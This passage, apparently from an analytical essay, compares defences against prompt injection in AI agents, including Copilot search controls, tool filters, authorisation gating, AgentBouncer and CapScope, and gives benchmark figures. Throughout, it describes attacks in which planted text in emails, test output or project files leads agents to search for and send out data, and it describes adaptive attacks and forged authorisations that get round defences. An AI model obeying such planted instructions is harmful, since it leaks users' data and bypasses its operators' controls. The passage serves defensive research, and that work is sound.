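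Microsoft gives the example of a marketing specialist at an imaginary company. The company has a budgeting site that few employees know about, and the site's owner never set proper permissions, so the specialist can open it. When he asks Copilot about budgets, Copilot answers from that site. After the administrator turns on the allowed list and leaves the site off it, the same question no longer brings up the budget, though his permissions have not changed.

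The other control, Restricted Content Discovery, instead leaves everything searchable by default and lets an administrator hide particular sites from company-wide search and Copilot. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* recommends it for sites with the highest risk of oversharing. Anyone with permission can still open a file on a hidden site.

Until July 2026, a file on a hidden site still appeared in a user's searches and in Copilot's answers if that user had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft (2026) then announced that such files would stop appearing. Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) describes this change as closing a corner case and unlikely to have a dramatic effect.

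Removing the exception for recently used files may matter more to an intruder than to most employees. Someone who takes over a payroll clerk's account probably wants the files the clerk worked on yesterday, which the old exception left visible. But the removal also stops Copilot from searching the documents the clerk uses every day. The allowed list still has a similar exception, covering up to 2,000 recent items.

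Microsoft warns that both controls limit the content Copilot can draw on, and that overusing Restricted Content Discovery can lead to "inaccurate or incomplete results". It doesn't quantify the loss or say how many attacks either control prevents. It presents both as temporary measures while a company reviews its permissions, so it seems to accept much of the obscurity objection. Office 365 IT Pros is more favorable to Restricted Content Discovery, ranking it among the most important controls for a company adopting Copilot.

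Neither control hides a user's email, so neither would have protected the login code in the SearchLeak demonstration. They also don't affect searches within a single site, so an intruder who knows that the budgeting site exists can still go there and search it. Hiding a site with more than 500,000 items can need over a week to take full effect, whereas the allowed list works within an hour.

### Hiding tools the task doesn't need

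An organisation can also leave the files searchable but limit the agent's tools. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated workplaces, tested a simple version of this and other defences on GPT-4o, using 97 ordinary tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack.

A tool filter runs before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The model receives the user's request and the full list of tools and selects the ones it needs, and the software withholds the rest. If the user asks for a summary of some emails, the model might keep only the tool that reads email, so text planted in one of them can't make the agent send email.

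The filter let through only about 7% of attacks. The test of proportion compares the share of attacks prevented with the share of completed tasks lost, so it requires the rates of attack success and task completion with and without the filter. Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, recalculated these rates from AgentDojo's published logs for 76 of the tasks. With the filter, the attack success rate fell from 45.7% to 6.5%, so the share of successful attacks prevented was (45.7 − 6.5) / 45.7, or 86%. The task completion rate rose slightly, from 67.1% to 69.7%, so the share of tasks lost was (67.1 − 69.7) / 67.1, or about −4%.

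Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, give figures that lead to a different answer on cost:

| Figures from | Attack success, no filter | Attack success, filter | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, filter | Attacks prevented | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 45.7% | 6.5% | 67.1% | 69.7% | 86% | −4% |
| Bhagwatkar and colleagues | 57.7% | 6.8% | 83.0% | 73.1% | 88% | 12% |

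Sources disagree mainly about how well GPT-4o performs with no defence. Debenedetti and colleagues report 69.0%, close to Shavit's figure, so the filter probably reduced performance little or not at all on these tasks. The small gain could be chance. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) reports a separate run in which the filtered agent completed 68.0% of tasks, which is also consistent with little or no loss.

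On Shavit's figures, the filter would be justified if attacks did any harm at all. On the less favourable figures, with one task in a thousand under attack, it would be justified only if a successful attack did nearly 200 times as much harm as a completed task does good. If attacks fooled a newer model only a tenth as often and the filter caused just as many tasks to fail, that threshold would rise to nearly 2,000 times. Shavit's small trial with GPT-5.2 suggests that such a drop in successful attacks is plausible, since the same style of attack failed in all 20 runs without any defence.

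A tool filter can't stop an attack that needs only the tools required for the user's task, as happens in 17% of AgentDojo's cases. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 45.7% of cases overall. If the same rate held for this 17%, those attacks would succeed in about 8% of all cases (17% × 45.7%). That is close to the roughly 7% that succeeded despite the filter, so a more careful choice of tools might not have stopped many more.

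The filter removes every tool the task doesn't need, including those that send money, delete files and post messages, so its results don't measure the effect of limiting discovery alone. Debenedetti and colleagues say it works in many cases because the user's task only requires reading data, while the attacker's task requires writing it. For the supplier contract, the filter would keep search, which the task needs to start, and remove the email tool, so the agent could still search for files but couldn't email what it found.

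### Attackers who adapt and tasks that change

AgentDojo's standard attack uses a fixed text, whereas a real attacker can study a defence and try again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences tested, though many had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped every standard AgentDojo attack by having a model clean each tool's output, and concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak.

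Limits on tools seem to hold up better than attempts to recognise malicious text. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates attacks that adapt to the defence. On GPT-4o mini, adapting raised the attack success rate against the text filter PIGuard from 6.6% to 14.8%. Adapting gained little against Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy on which tools and inputs the agent may use. This makes sense because rewording a message doesn't change which tools the agent has.

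Agents using Progent completed ordinary AgentDojo tasks about as well as undefended agents, but they did much worse on tasks that are harder to plan in advance. *AutoDojo* tested Progent on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of such tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday activities. Two models that completed 46.7% and 36.7% of the tasks without a defence completed less than 7% with Progent, a relative drop of more than 80%.

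Debenedetti and colleagues had warned of the same weakness in their tool filter, which fails when the result of one call determines which tool the agent needs next. They also warned that in long sessions, planted text could stay in the prompt until a later task brought back the tools the attacker needed. Progent and the tool filter are different systems, so the AgentDyn result is only indirect evidence about the filter. But new findings are a common reason for an agent to change its plan, so agents that rely on discovery are likely to be among the worst affected.

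### Hiding tools until someone authorises them

Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a system that Iyer and Babu published in June 2026, chooses the visible tools again at every step. Each tool has a written contract that states what it needs in order to run, what it produces and whether its risk is low, medium or high. Medium- and high-risk tools also list the authorisations they require, such as confirmation of an email's recipient. The system works out a route to the user's goal, takes the tools that could run next on that route, and shows the agent those that pass this rule:

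V = {t ∈ F : ρ(t) = Low or α(t) ⊆ s}

V is the set of visible tools, F is the set of tools that could run next, ρ(t) is the risk of tool t, α(t) is the set of authorisations it requires, and s is the set of facts established so far. If a user asks the agent to reply to Dana's email about the budget, the agent can search for the email, read it and draft an answer, but it sees the sending tool only after the recipient has been confirmed.

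Iyer and Babu measure the remaining exposure by counting visible tools of medium or high risk:

AS = |{t ∈ V : ρ(t) ∈ {Medium, High}}|

Search and read tools are labeled low risk, so they add nothing to the count. An agent that can search an entire company drive but do nothing else has an attack surface of zero, as does one that can open only files it can already name. A weighted version of the formula, which adds 1 for a medium-risk tool and 4 for a high-risk one, also adds nothing for search.

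The system may even encourage searching. It penalises risky tools when it compares routes, and Iyer and Babu explain that if two routes reach the goal, it will prefer searching and reading first over deleting in one step. This sensibly protects against mistaken deletions, but it does not limit discovery.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar choice in a system that turns written company policies into rules for tool calls. If a draft rule requires the user's confirmation before a read-only lookup, the system drops the requirement for that lookup. Otherwise, an airline's agent would need approval to check a flight's status. Both systems fit premise 2, that controls based on whether a tool changes anything overlook discovery, although requiring approval before every search would be intolerable.

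In Iyer and Babu's own benchmark, the gating stopped every attempt to misuse the tools it restricts. Their simulated agent obeyed planted instructions whenever the tool they required was visible. Attacks succeeded every time when the agent saw all 100 tools, 25% of the time when it saw only the tools that could run next, and never when the authorisation rule applied too. The agent completed every task in all three set-ups. With seven real models, the rule also cut the attack success rate from 25% to zero, but the models used about 17% more text than without it.

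These figures are weak evidence of how often attacks would succeed elsewhere. The 25% matches the share of test tasks into which Iyer and Babu built a risky shortcut, and the zero follows from the design, because a model can't call a tool it doesn't have. The system also needs tuning. When they set the penalty for risk too low, it withheld tools that tasks needed and completed only 89% of the tasks.

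The guarantee depends on where an authorisation comes from. When Iyer and Babu let planted text forge authorisations, the attack success rate rose back to 25%, the same as without the rule. Keeping text and authorisation apart may be difficult in practice. In their benchmark, reading an email also establishes approval to delete it, and the design is safe only if that approval comes from the user or from verified details of the email, not its text. Strangers' text often reaches the agent through the search tools that the system leaves open, so every source of authorisation needs careful checking.

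### Judging each access against the task

Hiding a whole tool does little to limit a coding agent that has a shell, because the shell can do almost anything. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) puts the control below the shell. Whenever a tool tries to read or write a file, start a program or contact another computer, AgentBouncer stops the operation before the operating system carries it out. This includes listings, whichever command the agent uses.

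A fixed list of 60 rules approves routine operations. If neither that list nor an earlier decision covers an operation, a second model judges it. This model receives the user's task, the tool call and the agent's explanation for it, but not the results that tools return. It decides whether the access is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. It refuses unsafe access, and it requires more certainty about safety when the access isn't clearly necessary.

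An average task involved 28,167 such decisions, and the second model made only eight of them. AgentBouncer added 47 seconds to each task and about a third of a cent to its cost.

Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer with 85 attack goals, such as deleting system files or stealing data, and delivered each in four ways. They also ran ordinary bug repairs with no attack. They compared AgentBouncer with several alternatives, including AgentSpec (a set of hand-written rules about tool calls), and with a version of itself that had only the fixed list.

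| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks prevented | Tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | – | – |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% | 71% | 11% |
| AgentBouncer's fixed list only | 0% | 8.2% | 100% | 88% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 89% | −2% |

AgentBouncer's restrictions are about as proportionate as anyone could ask. The fixed list stopped every attack, but judgement was still necessary because the list also blocked the agent from saving changes to the code, which was the point of the task.

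AgentBouncer restricted sending data much more than reading it. In one attack, a program read a configuration file and tried to send its contents to an outside server. The second model allowed the program to read the file in three of the attack's four versions, since reading it does no harm by itself, but blocked it from sending the contents in all four. Most of the 36 successful attacks were also steps that looked harmless alone, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without misusing it. This follows from Joos and Pradel's assumptions that the agent can read passwords and keys on the computer and that these must never reach an untrusted outsider.

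AgentBouncer's mistakes about listing were mostly harmless. Commands that list a folder often look up the names of the files' owners in the system's record of user accounts, and AgentBouncer tended to block this lookup. These blocks made up 79% of the false alarms during attacks, but the commands still ran and showed the owners' ID numbers instead of their names.

The second model's approvals can also be too broad, because it may save time by extending approval of one file to everything in a folder above it. In one run, it approved a harmless read and extended that approval to a large system folder, which later let a malicious tool read a setting there. Attacks also succeeded twice as often (14% compared with 7%) when the attacker had put text in the user's task, which the second model reads.

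### Permissions that last for one session

AgentBouncer decides as the agent works, whereas CapScope, which Bouras and colleagues published in September 2026, sets its limits at the start. CapScope predicts what the task will need, and ordinary software turns that prediction into a limit on what any agent can do in that session. Text that the agents read later can't raise the limit, and no permissions carry over to the next session.

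Each agent then receives only some of the permissions the ceiling allows. In a bug repair, for example, one agent runs the tests and another edits the code. If an attacker plants an instruction in the test results to change a file, the agent that reads it cannot carry it out because it has no write permission. A single policy for the whole task would have to permit writing for the repair, so the agent running the tests could make the attacker's change.

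This division accounts for most of CapScope's advantage in the bug-repair experiment described earlier. CapScope prevented 94% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, compared with 30% for a single policy, and both lost 6% of repairs.

All three attacks that CapScope let through came from a project instruction file that the agents load automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that such attacks can succeed when a permission is wider than the job requires, or when planted text influences how one agent describes a job to another. Two of the seven failed repairs failed because the prediction left out permission to edit the file with the bug.

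CapScope still allows listing and searching through the shell, and by default it lets all agents read the project's files. Bouras and colleagues point out that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data. CapScope's first step depends on a list of file names, and Bouras and colleagues did not test what happens when one of those names contains an instruction, as in Tenable's attack on GitHub's coding assistant.

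### The missing experiment

Testing premise 3 directly would mean restricting only listing and search, keeping read permissions the same, and measuring both attacks and completed tasks. No published study appears to have done this. Microsoft describes controls on listing and search but gives no measurements of their effects. The measurements for the tool filter, the gating system, AgentBouncer and CapScope mostly cover restrictions on writing, running commands and sending.

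AgentSpec, one of the systems Joos and Pradel compared with AgentBouncer, has a rule about commands that list folders. But they measured all of its rules together, and another rule, which refused any use of Python, caused much of the disruption to ordinary tasks.

Shavit's system asks a model to plan which tools a task needs, then blocks calls to any others. He sorted AgentDojo's 69 tools into 44 that only read the user's own data, one that opens web pages, and 24 that change or send something. The first group includes the listing and search tools. He then replayed the logs of GPT-4o's runs under two policies. One blocked every unplanned tool, and the other also allowed the 44 that only read the user's data.

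| | Every unplanned tool blocked | The 44 reading, listing and search tools always allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks with a blocked call | 16.2% | 8.8% |
| Attacks whose first harmful call gets through | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Attacks whose first call of any kind gets through | 10.2% | 17.8% |

According to the first two rows, restricting listing and search tools prevented no attacks and interfered with a further 7.4% of ordinary tasks. Shavit concludes that an agent can safely have these tools as long as something checks the calls that write or send. That would be a strong objection to premise 3.

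However, the way the middle row is measured made its result almost inevitable. It records only whether the system would block the first malicious call that isn't a read, a listing or a search, and under this policy that doesn't depend on what happened to earlier calls. Suppose planted text tells an agent to search the user's mail for a password and email it to the attacker, and the user's task requires sending email. Blocking the search would leave the agent with no password to send, but the attack would still count as a success in the middle row because the system would allow the email.

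The last row has the opposite fault, because it counts an attack as stopped if the system blocks its first step, even if that step was a search the attacker didn't need. By that measure, restricting the 44 tools prevented 43% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The true figure depends on how many attacks needed the blocked search to do harm, which these rates don't measure.

Shavit's results are more informative about usefulness. In the strictest version of his system, 32 of the 73 calls that it wrongly flagged in one set of ordinary runs were reads, listings or searches. Most of them read chat messages, listed the chat channels or listed a channel's members. A model that plans from the request alone evidently finds it hard to predict what an agent will have to look up. (The tool that opens web pages was different. Always allowing that one as well raised the rate for harmful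 calls from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out.)

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discovery, because the 44 tools include some that open an item the agent can already name. It also assumes blocking a call doesn't change what the agent does next, though a real agent might find another way to finish the task or carry out the attack.

A better experiment would give two groups of agents the same tasks and read permissions, but let only one group list and search. No agent would have a shell. Some tasks would have to require sending messages, so that outbound communication couldn't simply be blocked, and some attacks would have to omit the name of their target. The researchers would record searches made on an attacker's instructions as well as completed thefts. A company that uses Restricted Content Discovery could test the effect on usefulness fairly easily,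 by hiding some sites and comparing how often Copilot answers employees' questions correctly.
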